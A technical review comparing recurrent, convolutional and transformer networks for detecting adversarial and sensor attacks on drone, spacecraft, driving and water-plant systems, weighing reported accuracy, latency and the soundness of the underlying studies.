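Besides multiplying, a recurrent network has to calculate σ and tanh, which can be slow on small processors. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) reports on a small gated recurrent network running on microcontrollers, the simple chips found in sensors and appliances. On an MSP430, the network took about 54 seconds to process a window of 128 samples. Replacing the σ and tanh calculations with a table of 256 stored values cut this to about 1.8 seconds. On an Arduino Uno, which can multiply in hardware, the same change made the network only 1.5 times as fast.

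An LSTM also has to process the steps in a window in order. It can't begin step 7 until it has hₜ₋₁ from step 6, so a window of 120 steps takes 120 calculations in a row. A convolution applies the same filter at every step, and none of those calculations depends on another in the same layer, so a graphics processor (GPU) can do them all at once. Only the layers have to run in order, so a network with six convolutional layers has six stages, however long the window is.

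A small LSTM also leaves most of a GPU idle, because each step involves little arithmetic. *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists 3.82 ms on a CPU and 4.62 ms on a GPU for its LSTM-based detector. This comparison may be unreliable, because the same table gives identical CPU and GPU times for each of the four other methods.

An LSTM processes a window one step at a time, so a long window can make it miss a deadline. *Two-Stage Personalized Gait Phase Estimation in Stroke Survivors During Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (Ryu and Hur, 2026) tested three networks on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots. Each network read the last 120 samples from a motion sensor on the thigh and had 10 ms to answer. The LSTM missed 6.6% of its deadlines. The TCN missed none, and neither did a transformer, a network that compares all the steps in a window with each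 other. The GPU was also retraining part of each model during the test, so competition for the processor may have contributed to the LSTM's misses.

An LSTM can run faster than a 1D CNN when the window is short. *Energy and Latency First* (Bothe, Saffar and Varshney, 2026) compared eight models that predict when a phone will switch to another base station. The input was 8 steps of 21 signal strengths, and the models ran on a server CPU. The median time was 0.65 ms for the LSTM, 0.77 ms for a transformer and 0.95 ms for a 1D CNN. A compact network with 16,753 parameters took 1.25 ms, longer than the 1D CNN, which has 81,217. Both the processor and the window length differed from those in the earlier tests, so these results can't show how much of the reversal is due to window length alone.

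Gradient-boosted decision trees were the fastest model, taking 0.25 ms including the time to compute 247 hand-made features. They were also the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no missed events and no false alarms. The 1D CNN scored 0.914 and the LSTM 0.785. Trees may have had an advantage because a fixed rule on signal strengths defines a switch, whereas an attacker follows no such rule. Even so, trees train quickly and would make a sensible baseline for any detector that reads a short window of sensor values.

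### Keeping results from one step to the next

At each of the drone's control steps, the LSTM's ten-step window adds one new step and keeps nine from the previous window. A windowed LSTM clears its memory and processes all ten steps again, which takes 592,000 multiplications. A stateful LSTM keeps h and c and processes only the newest step, which takes 59,200.

The sensor delivers a sample every 20 ms, so the detector must finish within that time. On the MSP430, reading a full window takes about 1.8 seconds and misses the deadline. Reading one sample at a time meets it, taking 13 ms on average and at most 14 ms. The Arduino needs about 9 ms per sample.

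Switching the drone LSTM to stateful operation would change its results, because it was trained on ten-step sequences that each began with an empty memory. After 200 steps in flight, its memory could hold values that never occurred in training. Engineers should therefore train and test a stateful detector on whole flights. A stateful LSTM may also retain the effects of an attack for longer than the windowed version, which retains none ten steps after the last corrupted reading. That could help it recognise a slow attack, or it could prolong a false alarm.

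A CNN can avoid the repeated work by running its convolutions one step at a time. *Continual Inference* (Hedegaard and Iosifidis, 2022) describes a software library that does this with the weights from ordinary training. The outputs match those of the windowed network as long as both use the same stretch of input, and the computation per step falls roughly in proportion to the length of that stretch.

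A convolutional network can process a stream one step at a time in two ways. In *Real-Time Streamable Generative Speech Restoration with Flow Matching* (2025), each layer stores its last few inputs and applies its filter only at the newest step. In *Continual 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Real-time Processing of Videos* (2021), each layer multiplies a new frame by all the filter weights at once, stores the partial results and adds them up as later frames arrive.

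For the 1D layer in the table, the number of multiplications per control step drops from 144,000 to 14,400, about a quarter of what the stateful LSTM needs. The layer has to store two past steps, or 96 values, while the LSTM stores 200 values for h and c. The storage comparison changes with longer histories, because a three-step filter with a dilation of 8 has to keep 16 past steps. Bai and colleagues list this storage as one of the TCN's disadvantages.

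Running step by step also exposes a delay that a test on recorded data can hide. Many CNNs centre each filter on the step it describes, so a three-step filter needs the next reading before it can produce an output. Hedegaard and Iosifidis give the delay in steps as:

d = f − p − 1

Here f is the number of steps that influence one output, and p is the number of zeros that the network adds at the start of the sequence. Six centred layers of three-step filters have f = 13 and p = 6, so their output arrives six steps late. At 0.05 seconds per step, that would be a 0.3-second delay for the drone, however fast its processor is. Causal filters have p = f − 1, so they avoid this delay.

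Detectors that move their window several steps at a time can also reuse earlier results. With windows that overlapped by half, *TinyDéjàVu* (2025) cut inference time on a PC by a factor of two to six. It also ran on a microcontroller with 340 kB of memory. Some of the original networks needed up to 180 MB and could not run on the microcontroller, so there is no before-and-after comparison there.

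### The general comparison since 2018

In 2018, Bai and colleagues compared a TCN with an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (a close relative of the LSTM) and a simple recurrent network, all of about the same size on each task. They used eleven tasks that researchers had often used to test recurrent networks, including music, text and artificial memory tests. The TCN had the best result on nine, which challenged most practitioners' view of recurrent networks as the default for sequences. It nearly tied with the gated recurrent unit on adding two marked numbers in a long sequence, but a well-tuned LSTM clearly beat it on word prediction in a small text collection.

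The memory test is the most relevant to slow attacks. The network reads ten digits, then a long run of zeros, and has to repeat the digits at the end. The TCN was 100% accurate at every length. The LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the sequence length reached 50 steps, and the gated recurrent unit's did so before 200. The trained LSTM failed to retain the digits, although an LSTM can in principle hold information indefinitely. Detecting slow drift is easier because it requires only a running total, not ten exact digits, but the result is still a good reason to test an LSTM's memory on attacks of the expected length before relying on it.

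None of the eleven tasks involved attacks, and the published comparison covers prediction quality, not inference time. Newer studies support parts of the conclusion. On the phone data, the 1D CNN was much more accurate than the LSTM. In the walking study, the TCN's error was 3.24% of a gait cycle and the LSTM's was 3.52%, but the differences among the five participants were larger than this gap. *FlapKAD* (Li, 2026) tested eight architectures on simulated flapping-wing flight and found no consistent benefit from more complex designs. A causal 1D CNN is therefore a reasonable first choice for a time series, with an LSTM trained on the same windows as a check.

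### Gated recurrent units, hybrids and small transformers

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works like an LSTM but has two gates instead of three and no separate memory vector. It needs three blocks of weights instead of four, so the drone detector, with 48 inputs and 100 units, would need 44,700 parameters and a quarter fewer multiplications than with an LSTM. A GRU still has to process time steps in order, so long windows slow it down too.

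CNN-LSTM hybrids take less time than plain LSTMs because convolution and pooling layers shorten the sequence before the LSTM processes it. If four pooling layers each halve a window of 200 readings, the LSTM processes only 12 steps. In Kravchik and Shabtai's tests, a hybrid with three LSTM layers took about a seventh as long as a plain three-layer LSTM, though a CNN without LSTM layers was even faster.

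A transformer relates every step to every other step through an operation called attention. For T steps of d values each, attention needs about 4Td² multiplications for its weight matrices and 2T²d for the comparisons. The second term grows with the square of the window length but exceeds the first only when T is greater than 2d, so it is rarely a problem for short windows. In *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026), the running time of a combined CNN and transformer grew roughly in proportion to window length. At 20 steps it took 1.73 ms, compared with 0.13 ms for an LSTM of equal accuracy. The transformer did better in the walking study, where it had the lowest error of the three networks and missed no deadlines.

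Transformers can also reuse results from earlier steps. *Continual Transformers* (2022) showed this by rewriting attention to update one step at a time. *DeepCoT* (2025) extends the idea to deeper models and reports that earlier versions could not efficiently stack more than two layers.

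## Comparisons on drones, spacecraft and cars

Counting multiplications can show that a network is too slow, but measuring its accuracy requires a test on the task itself. The most direct test for a steering system is the drone experiment by Hickling and colleagues. The CNN detector reached 80% accuracy, while the LSTM detector reached about 90% and took a tiny fraction of the time. These differences can't be attributed to the architectures alone, because the two detectors also used different signals, covered different lengths of time and were trained on different data.

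### The drone course and the attack

Hickling and colleagues used AirSim, a simulator for autonomous vehicles that runs on the Unreal game engine. Each flight has one of two goals, chosen at random so that the policy can't memorise a single route. Both goals are 20 metres ahead of the start and 5 metres off the centre line. The policy earns 5 points for reaching the goal and loses 2 for a crash, with a bonus at each checkpoint and small rewards for getting closer. It trained for 1,500 flights, or about 24,000 control steps, and replayed the most instructive steps more often.

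Hickling and colleagues compared FGSM with BIM at several attack strengths. Going from one step to 10 or 20 raised the success rate by 15 to 18 percentage points. Success peaked at an ε of 5 brightness levels, where the distortion is noticeable, and fell at higher values. The team's explanation is that the policy still gives some turn command however badly the image is damaged, and that command may happen to be close to the original. They chose 20 steps at an ε of 1.

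The effect also depended on the drone's distance from a pillar. At 2 metres, the attack changed the yaw rate by about 53 degrees per second. At 3 metres, the change was only 21 to 26 degrees per second, too small to count as a success. At 1 metre, the change was zero at all seven bearings tested, perhaps because the pillar filled the image and left no edges to exploit. A detector's score therefore depends partly on where along the course the tester attacks.

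### Building the two detectors

Both detectors use only the SHAP values for the turn command. The drone flies at top speed throughout, so the values for the speed command hardly vary.

The CNN detector rescales its five SHAP images with a batch-normalisation layer before the first convolution. It has five fully connected layers. The first four use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the last outputs a score between 0 and 1.

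For the LSTM detector, Hickling and colleagues split the policy in two. The first half passes five depth images through convolutional layers and then a gated recurrent unit with 48 outputs. The second half computes the commands from those 48 values and the bearing and distance to the goal, and they need to apply DeepSHAP only to this half. The detector has an LSTM layer that uses ReLU instead of the standard tanh, followed by three fully connected layers and an output unit.

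The table lists the differences between the two detectors.

| | CNN detector | LSTM detector |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | SHAP values of 163,840 pixels | SHAP values of 48 hidden units |
| Steps per score | 5 | 10 |
| Training data | 4,000 states from training | 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked samples from dedicated flights |
| Training | 10 epochs, stochastic gradient descent | 1,000 epochs, AdaDelta |
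| Accuracy on training data | 97% | 95% |
| Accuracy on validation data | 90% | 91% |
| Accuracy in the final test | 80% | 90% |
| Time to compute SHAP values | 13.33 s | 0.019 s |
| Time to run the detector network | 0.162 s | 0.001 s |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The windows differ by more than the table shows, because each set of 48 values is based on five depth images. If those are the five latest images, ten successive sets cover 14 images.

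### Where the time went

The CNN detector takes 13.492 seconds per step in total, and the LSTM detector takes 0.020. Computing SHAP values, which happens before either detector network starts, accounts for 13.311 of the 13.472 seconds saved, or about 99%. Hickling and colleagues also gave the pixel SHAP values to a fully connected network without any convolution, and computing them still took 13.14 seconds, so an LSTM that read pixel SHAP values would have had the same delay.

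The drone paper's text gives a time of 20.8 to 21.1 seconds per step, but its table gives 13.33 seconds. Hickling and colleagues do not explain the difference or say which computer they used. With the longer time, the signal still accounts for about 99% of the saving.

Some of the 13 seconds looks avoidable. DeepSHAP repeats its calculation for every reference input, and the team used 30. It also seems to have calculated values for both commands, although the detector uses only the turning values. If the time is proportional to the number of references and the number of commands, using one of each would take about 0.22 seconds. That is still four times as long as the policy takes to make a decision, and values based on a single reference would be less reliable.

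Even if computing SHAP values took no time, the CNN would fall behind because it takes 0.162 seconds to run, about three times the 0.052 seconds the policy takes per decision. Reusing results from earlier steps would not help much. Although four of the five depth images stay the same from one step to the next, their SHAP values change with each new decision. A smaller CNN might keep up, but the team tested only one CNN.

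The LSTM detector's score is ready 0.020 seconds after the policy's decision, well before the next decision is complete. Hickling and colleagues therefore call the method real-time, which is fair for their simulator and computer. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) later lists what appears to be the same detector as real-time and over 90% accurate, but doesn't mention the simulation.

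### Why the accuracies differ

In the drone paper, the CNN and the LSTM had almost the same accuracy on validation data, at 90% and 91%. On test data from new flights, the CNN's accuracy fell to 80%, while the LSTM's was 90%. The paper's abstract gives the LSTM's accuracy as 91%, which matches the validation result, but the conclusion gives 90%, which matches the test result.

The training data may explain that fall. The CNN learned from states that Hickling and colleagues had saved during training. Stringing together these unrelated states gave poor examples for the LSTM, so they instead flew the drone through the training course and created a clean and an attacked sample at every step, much as they did in the final test. The LSTM therefore trained on far more data and under conditions closer to those of the test.

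Computing SHAP values is slow, which also limits how much data the CNN can have. Each sample takes 13.33 seconds, so 4,000 states and an attacked copy of each take about 30 hours. Matching the LSTM's 30,000 samples would take more than four and a half days. The smaller dataset may partly explain the CNN's lower accuracy.

Hickling and colleagues suggest another cause. Only about 61% of their attacks changed the turn command much, so the SHAP values may have looked nearly normal in the rest. That can't explain the gap on its own, because the LSTM faced the same kind of attack. However, the LSTM documentation doesn't specify how many of the ten steps in an attacked sample contained an attack. This matters because ten attacked steps are easier to recognise than one after nine clean ones.

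The fully connected network reached only 56% on the pixel SHAP values, where guessing would give 50%. The CNN reached 80% on the same kind of signal, which suggests that convolution helps with images. But the 56% comes from a preliminary test with no details of the training, and it may not apply to small inputs. In the image-classification work of Fidel and colleagues, a fully connected network did very well on 640 SHAP values.

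### A test that would isolate the network

Isolating the network's contribution would require changing the network while keeping the signal fixed. The table lists the combinations of signal and network that Hickling and colleagues reported, with their accuracies.

| Signal | Fully connected network | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth images | – | – | – |
| SHAP values of the pixels | 56% | 80% | – |
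| Activations of the 48 hidden units | – | – | – |
| SHAP values of the 48 hidden units | – | – | 90% |

No signal has results for both a CNN and an LSTM. The most useful missing result is for a 1D CNN on the 48 SHAP values, because it would allow a comparison with the LSTM on the signal that is fast enough to use. Hickling and colleagues ruled out a CNN here because 48 values do not form an image, but a 1D CNN could apply its filters along time instead. A CNN is also worth testing directly on the depth images. The team believed that the changes would be too small for it to recognise without SHAP values, but gave no result.

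The experiment could run as follows:

1. Record clean and attacked flights and divide them into training and test sets by whole flights, so that neighbouring steps never end up in both.
2. Compute every signal from the same steps, once with a 5-step window and once with a 10-step window.
3. Train each network on each signal with the same samples, the same number of tuning runs and several random starting points.
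4. Set every detector's threshold to the same false alarm rate, then compare detection rates on the test flights.
5. Measure the time from the arrival of the depth image to the score, on one computer, with the policy running.

Differences within a row would then come from the network, and differences within a column from the signal. The test set has to be large. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked states, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points if the states are independent. Consecutive steps of a flight resemble each other, so the real margin is wider, and the experimenter should estimate it by resampling whole flights. A test of this size could confirm a ten-point gap in accuracy fairly easily but might miss a two-point gap.

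### LSTM and transformer on a Mars lander

Later work by Aouf's group comes closer to a controlled comparison. *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024) summarises the group's project on guidance, navigation and control for the European Space Agency. One part concerns a simulated Mars lander that steers by camera. One policy controls the lander above 400 metres, a second from there down to 30 metres, and a third during the final descent. Without attacks, the lander touched down softly in all 300 test episodes.

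The group trained an LSTM and a transformer on 30,000 clean and 30,000 attacked sets to detect FGSM attacks. Both models take SHAP values as input. The table gives their accuracies.

| Test | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test samples | 97.16% | 96.58% |
| Descents with an attack from a random step until touchdown | 96.06% | 97.89% |
| Descents with an attack lasting 30 steps | 90.16% | 92.92% |

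The LSTM was slightly better on separate samples but slightly worse during descents, so choosing a network from the separate-sample results alone would have selected the one that did worse in operation. All the gaps are below three points, and ESA gives no run times or results for repeated training, so the comparison does not justify a general preference for transformers.

Both networks lost five to six points in the 30-step test. The attack pushes the lander into positions it never reached in training, and it stays off course after the attack stops. The detector then has to recognise clean images of an unfamiliar situation as clean. This problem doesn't appear in experiments that, like the drone test, create an attacked copy of each state on a normal flight.

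Detection was noticeably less accurate at the weakest attack setting, an ε of 1/255, but the lander still landed successfully in every episode. Missing attacks this weak lowers the detector's score but does little harm to this lander.

### Reading one spacecraft image as a sequence

The other half of the project deals with a spacecraft approaching a satellite. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) also used an LSTM, but for a different purpose. The protected model is a CNN that estimates the satellite's position and orientation from one camera image. It outputs three numbers for position and six for orientation. Three angles could describe the orientation, but using six numbers avoids sudden jumps in the output when the satellite turns smoothly.

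The layer just before the outputs has 1,000 units. Wang and colleagues compute a SHAP value for each unit and each output, which gives nine rows of 1,000 values per image. The LSTM reads one row at a time, so its nine steps correspond to the nine outputs for a single image, and it carries nothing over to the next image. The team chose an LSTM because an attack can disturb all nine outputs together and they expected the outputs to depend on each other.

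The result is therefore not evidence that memory over time helps. The LSTM of Massoli and colleagues likewise read the layers of a face-recognition network. A detector with this design can score the first attacked image without waiting to fill a window.

There is also reason to doubt that this signal needs an LSTM. From Wang and colleagues' description, each output of the pose estimator seems to be a plain weighted sum of the 1,000 units. If so, each SHAP value is a fixed weight times the unit's deviation from its average. For example, if a unit is 2 above its average and has weights of 0.5 for the first output and −0.1 for the second, its SHAP values are 1 and −0.2. All nine rows would therefore contain the same 1,000 deviations, each row scaling them by its own fixed weights.

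An LSTM with 100 units needs about 4 million multiplications to process the nine rows. A fully connected layer with 100 units needs 100,000 multiplications to process the 1,000 deviations directly, and it doesn't need SHAP values. This layer might detect attacks just as well, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. They also did not report a run time, but they say the saving from using 1,000 units instead of all the pixels could meet the time constraints.

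### From rendered images to a laboratory

Wang and colleagues trained the pose estimator on rendered images of the Jason-1 satellite at distances from 60 down to 10 metres. On test images, its average error was 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation. They then attacked it with FGSM at strengths between 0.01 and 1, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range.

The detector's data consisted of 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked sets of SHAP values, divided at random into training and test sets. Its test accuracy was 99.90%. This figure is probably too high, because each approach consists of 2,500 images only about 2 centimetres apart, so a random split puts near-identical images in both sets. Copies of one image with different attack strengths can also end up in both.

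The team's next two tests are more informative. One used three more simulated approaches, and the other used photographs of a one-ninth-scale mock-up, taken by a camera on a robot arm in the group's laboratory. The team retrained the estimator and the detector on rendered images of the mock-up, so the detector had not been trained on any photographs. The photographs introduced sensor noise and different lighting, but the team cut out the satellite, placed it on a black background and then added the FGSM changes digitally.

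The table lists the accuracies alongside results from a separate simulation of the damage the attacks do. In that simulation, a simple guidance program moves the spacecraft towards a point 10 metres from the satellite while an attack alters 20 consecutive images. The attack starts at one of six distances and succeeds if the spacecraft misses the target point by more than a metre.

| FGSM strength ε | Accuracy, simulated approaches | Accuracy, laboratory photographs | Successful 20-image attacks (of 6) |
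|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 99.99% | 100% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 98.44% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 97.67% | 90.44% | 0 |

The paper reports averages of 99.21% for the simulated approaches and 96.29% for the laboratory, but the individual results in its tables average 99.52% and 97.78%. The journal version, *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2025), repeats the stated averages. This discrepancy matters less than the mix of attacks. An attack with a strength of 0.5 shifts almost every pixel by half the brightness range, which makes it easy to notice. Including such attacks raises the average, so the 90.44% result is more relevant for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

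That figure probably reflects missed attacks rather than false alarms. Clean photographs are the same at every attack strength, and the detector made no errors at the three highest strengths, so it rarely flags clean photographs. Wang and colleagues gave each photograph a 20% chance of starting an attack that continued for the next ten. Attacks therefore covered roughly 70% of the photographs, and the 9.56% error rate means the detector missed about 13% of the attacked ones. A detector that flagged every photograph would have been about 70% accurate, so accuracy on this test is not comparable with accuracy on the drone test, where half the states were clean.

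The weakest attacks were the hardest to detect. None of them made the simulated spacecraft miss, but they could still be harmful. The one-metre tolerance is generous for docking, and weak attacks disturbed the position estimates more on the photographs than on the rendered images. Stronger attacks were also not always more damaging. A 20-image attack succeeded from five distances at a strength of 0.05 but from only two at 0.1.

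In a later test, according to ESA, the group used a projector to cast the computed perturbation onto the mock-up. The detector's average rate of correct detection was 80%, compared with 96.29% for digital attacks. Room light and the camera's image processing alter the projected pattern before it reaches the pose estimator, so it differs from the clean FGSM noise the detector was trained on. These changes may also weaken the attack, but ESA's summary gives no pose errors for the projected version, so it isn't clear whether the missed attacks caused significant pose errors.

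### Interference with driving cameras

A network can also look for attacks in the camera images directly, with no SHAP values and no access to the protected model. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, built such a detector for cars that map sensor data straight to steering and braking. It handles three attacks:

- Poltergeist uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture.
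- Electromagnetic signal injection interferes with the camera's circuits and produces coloured strips.
- "Steal Now, Attack Later" adds a bounded digital change that makes object detectors report objects that aren't there.

The attacker has no access to the driving model and can't query it. The first two attacks are closer to sensor tampering than to FGSM, because neither requires computing a gradient.

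The detector takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. A small CNN reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer layer compares the three cameras, and another compares the current images with the previous ones. The idea is that real scenes look consistent across cameras and change little in a twentieth of a second, while an attack disrupts at least one of these patterns. The final layer labels the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks.

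Sahu and colleagues recorded images in CARLA, a driving simulator, with separate routes for training and testing. They compared the detector with four others on the same 4,450 test samples, 40% of which were clean:

| Detector | Accuracy | Clean images labelled as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA anomaly detector, first version | 40.2% | 0.7% |
| Kernel PCA anomaly detector, second version | 40.0% | 0% |
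| Sharpness measure | 58.5% | 89.8% |
| CyberDet, a CNN | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| AD² | 100% | 100% |

The anomaly detectors look for images that differ from normal ones. They recognised every blurred image, but the second version labelled everything else as electromagnetic interference. The sharpness measure also detected the blur, but it detected none of the digital attacks and only 12% of the electromagnetic ones. CyberDet is the main competitor, and the comparison between the two is fairer than the one on the drone because both use camera images from the same recordings. The transformer layers or other differences between the networks may account for the remaining 1.9 points. Sahu and colleagues did not include an LSTM.

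CyberDet has about 21 times as many parameters as AD² (23.5 million compared with 1.1 million) but takes only 1.6 times as long per sample (0.26 ms compared with 0.16 ms on a workstation graphics card). Both times are negligible next to the 50 ms between images, so the difference would matter only on a much weaker computer.

The perfect score may overstate the detector's accuracy. Training and testing used different routes but the same simulator and three attack programs, so the network may have learned to recognise those programs' blur and coloured strips rather than inconsistency in general. Karkar and colleagues found that image-only detectors can do no better than chance on unfamiliar attacks, so a useful next test would leave one attack out of the training data. Zero false alarms on 1,780 clean samples is also compatible with a true rate of about 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds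 at 20 images per second.

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers know nothing about the detector. They argue that adapting an attack to the detector would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would disrupt. That argument doesn't apply to the digital attack, where the attacker controls each pixel directly.

### Detection and completed journeys

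Even an accurate detector is useful only if its alarms make journeys safer. Sahu and colleagues measured how attacks affect whole journeys, using two driving models on a 1,130-metre route in dense simulated traffic. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. The table gives some of the results for a car making 20 decisions per second.

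| Attack | Attacked steps | Transfuser, driving score | Interfuser, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | Every step | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Electromagnetic, high severity | Every step | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Electromagnetic, high severity | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Electromagnetic, high severity | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

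Blur did more damage the more often it occurred, and even two blurred moments per second reduced Transfuser's score by almost two thirds. The electromagnetic attacks showed no such pattern. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than without any, because it drove so cautiously on the undisturbed drive that it ran out of time. Judging by the collision counts, each setting appears to have been tested in one drive, and Sahu and colleagues note that a slight change in one decision can alter the traffic for the rest of a drive. Single rows of this table are therefore weak evidence, though the drop under constant blur is too large to be chance.

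These drives tested only the attacks. Sahu and colleagues ran the detector on recorded images, so its alarms never affected how a car drove. They leave switching to a safe backup controller and testing in real vehicles for future work.

The drone study by Hickling and colleagues has the same gap, as it reports no flight in which the detector improved course completion. They switched off the potential field during the attacks to represent a drone that can no longer recognise obstacles, which is reasonable if the field depends on the same sensor as the policy. The right baseline for the 35% completion rate under attack is therefore the 80% without the field, not the 97% in the abstract. The paper's conclusion gives the reduction as 56%, which matches the relative fall from 80% to 35%.

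The 80% baseline is slightly uncertain because one of the paper's tables lists it under a policy trained without the potential field, while the attacked policy was trained with it. The paper also doesn't say how many flights the 35% is based on. If there were 100, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

Course completion would also be a poor measure of this detector's benefit, because its only response is to stop the drone. A correct alarm may prevent a crash, but the drone still doesn't reach the goal, and a false alarm ends a flight that might have succeeded. A fair test would compare flights on the same courses, with and without attacks and with the detector on and off, and count crashes, stops and completed flights separately.

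Such a test should also run on the drone's own computer. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that researchers have tried few of these defences on real small drones, where power is limited, vibration blurs the camera image and the flight controller has its own deadlines. It calls the trade-off between accuracy and computation on such hardware unresolved. Vibration blur is a particular concern for a detector like AD², which has learned to treat blur as a sign of attack.

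## Comparisons on sensor and command streams

Studies of intrusion detectors often give a CNN and an LSTM the same input, which none of the drone, spacecraft and car experiments did. The intrusion studies' scores don't show how well either network would detect FGSM or BIM attacks, but they are better evidence of how the two compare in accuracy and speed on the same time series.

### Predicting a water plant's readings

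Kravchik and Shabtai used recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore that treats water in six stages. Its 51 sensors, pumps and valves report once per second. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks in total.

Their detectors learn only from normal operation:

1. The network reads a stretch of past readings and predicts the next value for every sensor, pump and valve.
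2. The program computes e, the absolute difference between each prediction and the actual value.
3. It compares each error with the usual error for that signal, z = |e − μ| / σ, where μ is the mean error and σ its standard deviation.
4. It raises an alarm if the largest z stays above a threshold T for at least W seconds.

Suppose the network's prediction of a tank's level is off by 2 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. If an attacker freezes the sensor and the error grows to 6 mm, z is 4. With T = 3 and W = 50, the alarm comes after 50 seconds. A pump switching on can also cause a large error, but one too brief to trigger the alarm.

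Kravchik and Shabtai judged the networks by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (another name for the detection rate):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

They counted whole attacks, not seconds. The table gives average scores over repeated runs, each with the best settings the researchers found.

| Network | Time for one test pass | Model size | F1, stage 3 | F1, stage 4 | F1, stage 5 | F1, whole plant |
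|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 2 layers | 34 s | 0.3 MB | 0.850 | 0.870 | 0.656 | 0.632 |
| CNN, 4 layers | 58 s | 0.5 MB | 0.858 | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.688 |
| CNN, 8 layers | 47 s | 66 MB | 0.918 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.775 |
| 4 CNN layers, then 3 LSTM layers | 80 s | 23 MB | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.646 |
| LSTM, 3 layers | 570 s | 16 MB | 0.787 | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.626 |

The four-layer and eight-layer CNNs beat the plain LSTM in every column and ran at least nine times as fast. Training times differed even more, at 64 seconds per pass for the four-layer CNN and 2,350 for the LSTM. The hybrid had the highest F1 in stages 3, 4 and 5, though only by a small margin in stages 4 and 5, so recurrent layers may still help after convolution has shortened the sequence. Only the smaller CNNs save memory, since the eight-layer CNN is four times the size of the LSTM.

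The LSTM lost the comparison despite having one of the lowest training errors of all the networks. This kind of detector relies on its predictions being wrong during an attack, and a network that predicts normal readings more accurately does not necessarily make more obvious errors during an attack.

The difference in speed matters little for running a detector at this plant, where a new reading arrives every second. Even if the LSTM's 570 seconds covered only the fifth of the normal recording that the researchers held back for testing, it took about 6 ms per reading. The CNN's speed is mainly useful for retraining it and trying more settings.

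### How many attacks the CNN found

For their main result, Kravchik and Shabtai trained a separate CNN for each stage and combined the alarms, detecting 32 of the 36 attacks. The other four were missed in every run. According to the plant's records, those four did not have their intended effect, so there was little to detect.

On average, a single run found fewer than 32 of the 36 attacks. The paper also lists the four-layer CNN's recall for each attack, apparently the share of runs that detected it. Three attacks have a recall of only 0.2, and the 36 values add up to 29.5, which would be the average number of attacks detected per run. The stated overall recall of 0.853 is also below 32/36, or 0.889.

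There is no matching count for the LSTM, so the 32 attacks can't be used to compare the networks. An earlier LSTM-based detector by Inoue and others missed 23 of the 36 attacks, but it used a different alarm rule.

Two of Kravchik and Shabtai's choices also favor the CNN's count. They chose the alarm settings T and W for the best F1, and only the four-day recording contains attacks, so they must have tuned the alarm on the same attacks they reported. They also accepted alarms that began shortly after an attack ended. They reasoned correctly that the plant can behave abnormally long after an intruder has left, but an alarm at that point comes too late to prevent an overflow.

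### Lighter methods on the same data

A year later, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, asked whether a simpler method than a CNN would be enough. The candidates included autoencoders and principal component analysis (PCA), which isn't a neural network. PCA finds the combinations of signals that normally vary together and reconstructs each reading from a few of them. If flow into a tank always rises when a valve opens, PCA reconstructs a reading with an open valve and no flow badly, so that reading stands out.

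The researchers scored detection second by second rather than attack by attack. On SWaT, the CNN reached an F1 of 0.871 and a plain autoencoder reached 0.844. PCA reached 0.817 on single readings and 0.879 on windows of seven readings taken five seconds apart. The researchers had also tried LSTM autoencoders, but found the simplest design best.

PCA also needs far less computation. On BATADAL, a simulated water-distribution network, one training pass took 0.06 seconds for PCA on single readings and 0.88 seconds for an eight-layer CNN. The PCA model took up 6 kB and the CNN 3.7 MB. Both methods detected all seven attacks, and the CNN raised one false alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai suspect that PCA does well on SWaT because many relationships between the plant's signals are linear. Any study claiming that a plant needs a CNN or an LSTM should therefore use PCA as a baseline.

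Window length had a larger effect than the choice of method. Lengthening the window from one reading to seven raised PCA's F1 on SWaT by 0.06, whereas the best PCA and the CNN differed by 0.008. On BATADAL, where readings are an hour apart, lengthening it from one reading to ten cut PCA's F1 from 0.875 to 0.479. If two networks are compared using different windows, the difference in their scores could easily come from the windows rather than the networks.

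### What SWaT scores are worth now

Researchers still use SWaT. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests several detectors on it, but warns that the scores are not directly comparable because its LSTM autoencoder is scored on sequences and the others on single readings. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports an F1 of about 0.98 for an LSTM that reads ten signals over ten seconds. It also notes that none of the SWaT studies it compares itself with measured their detectors' computing resource use.

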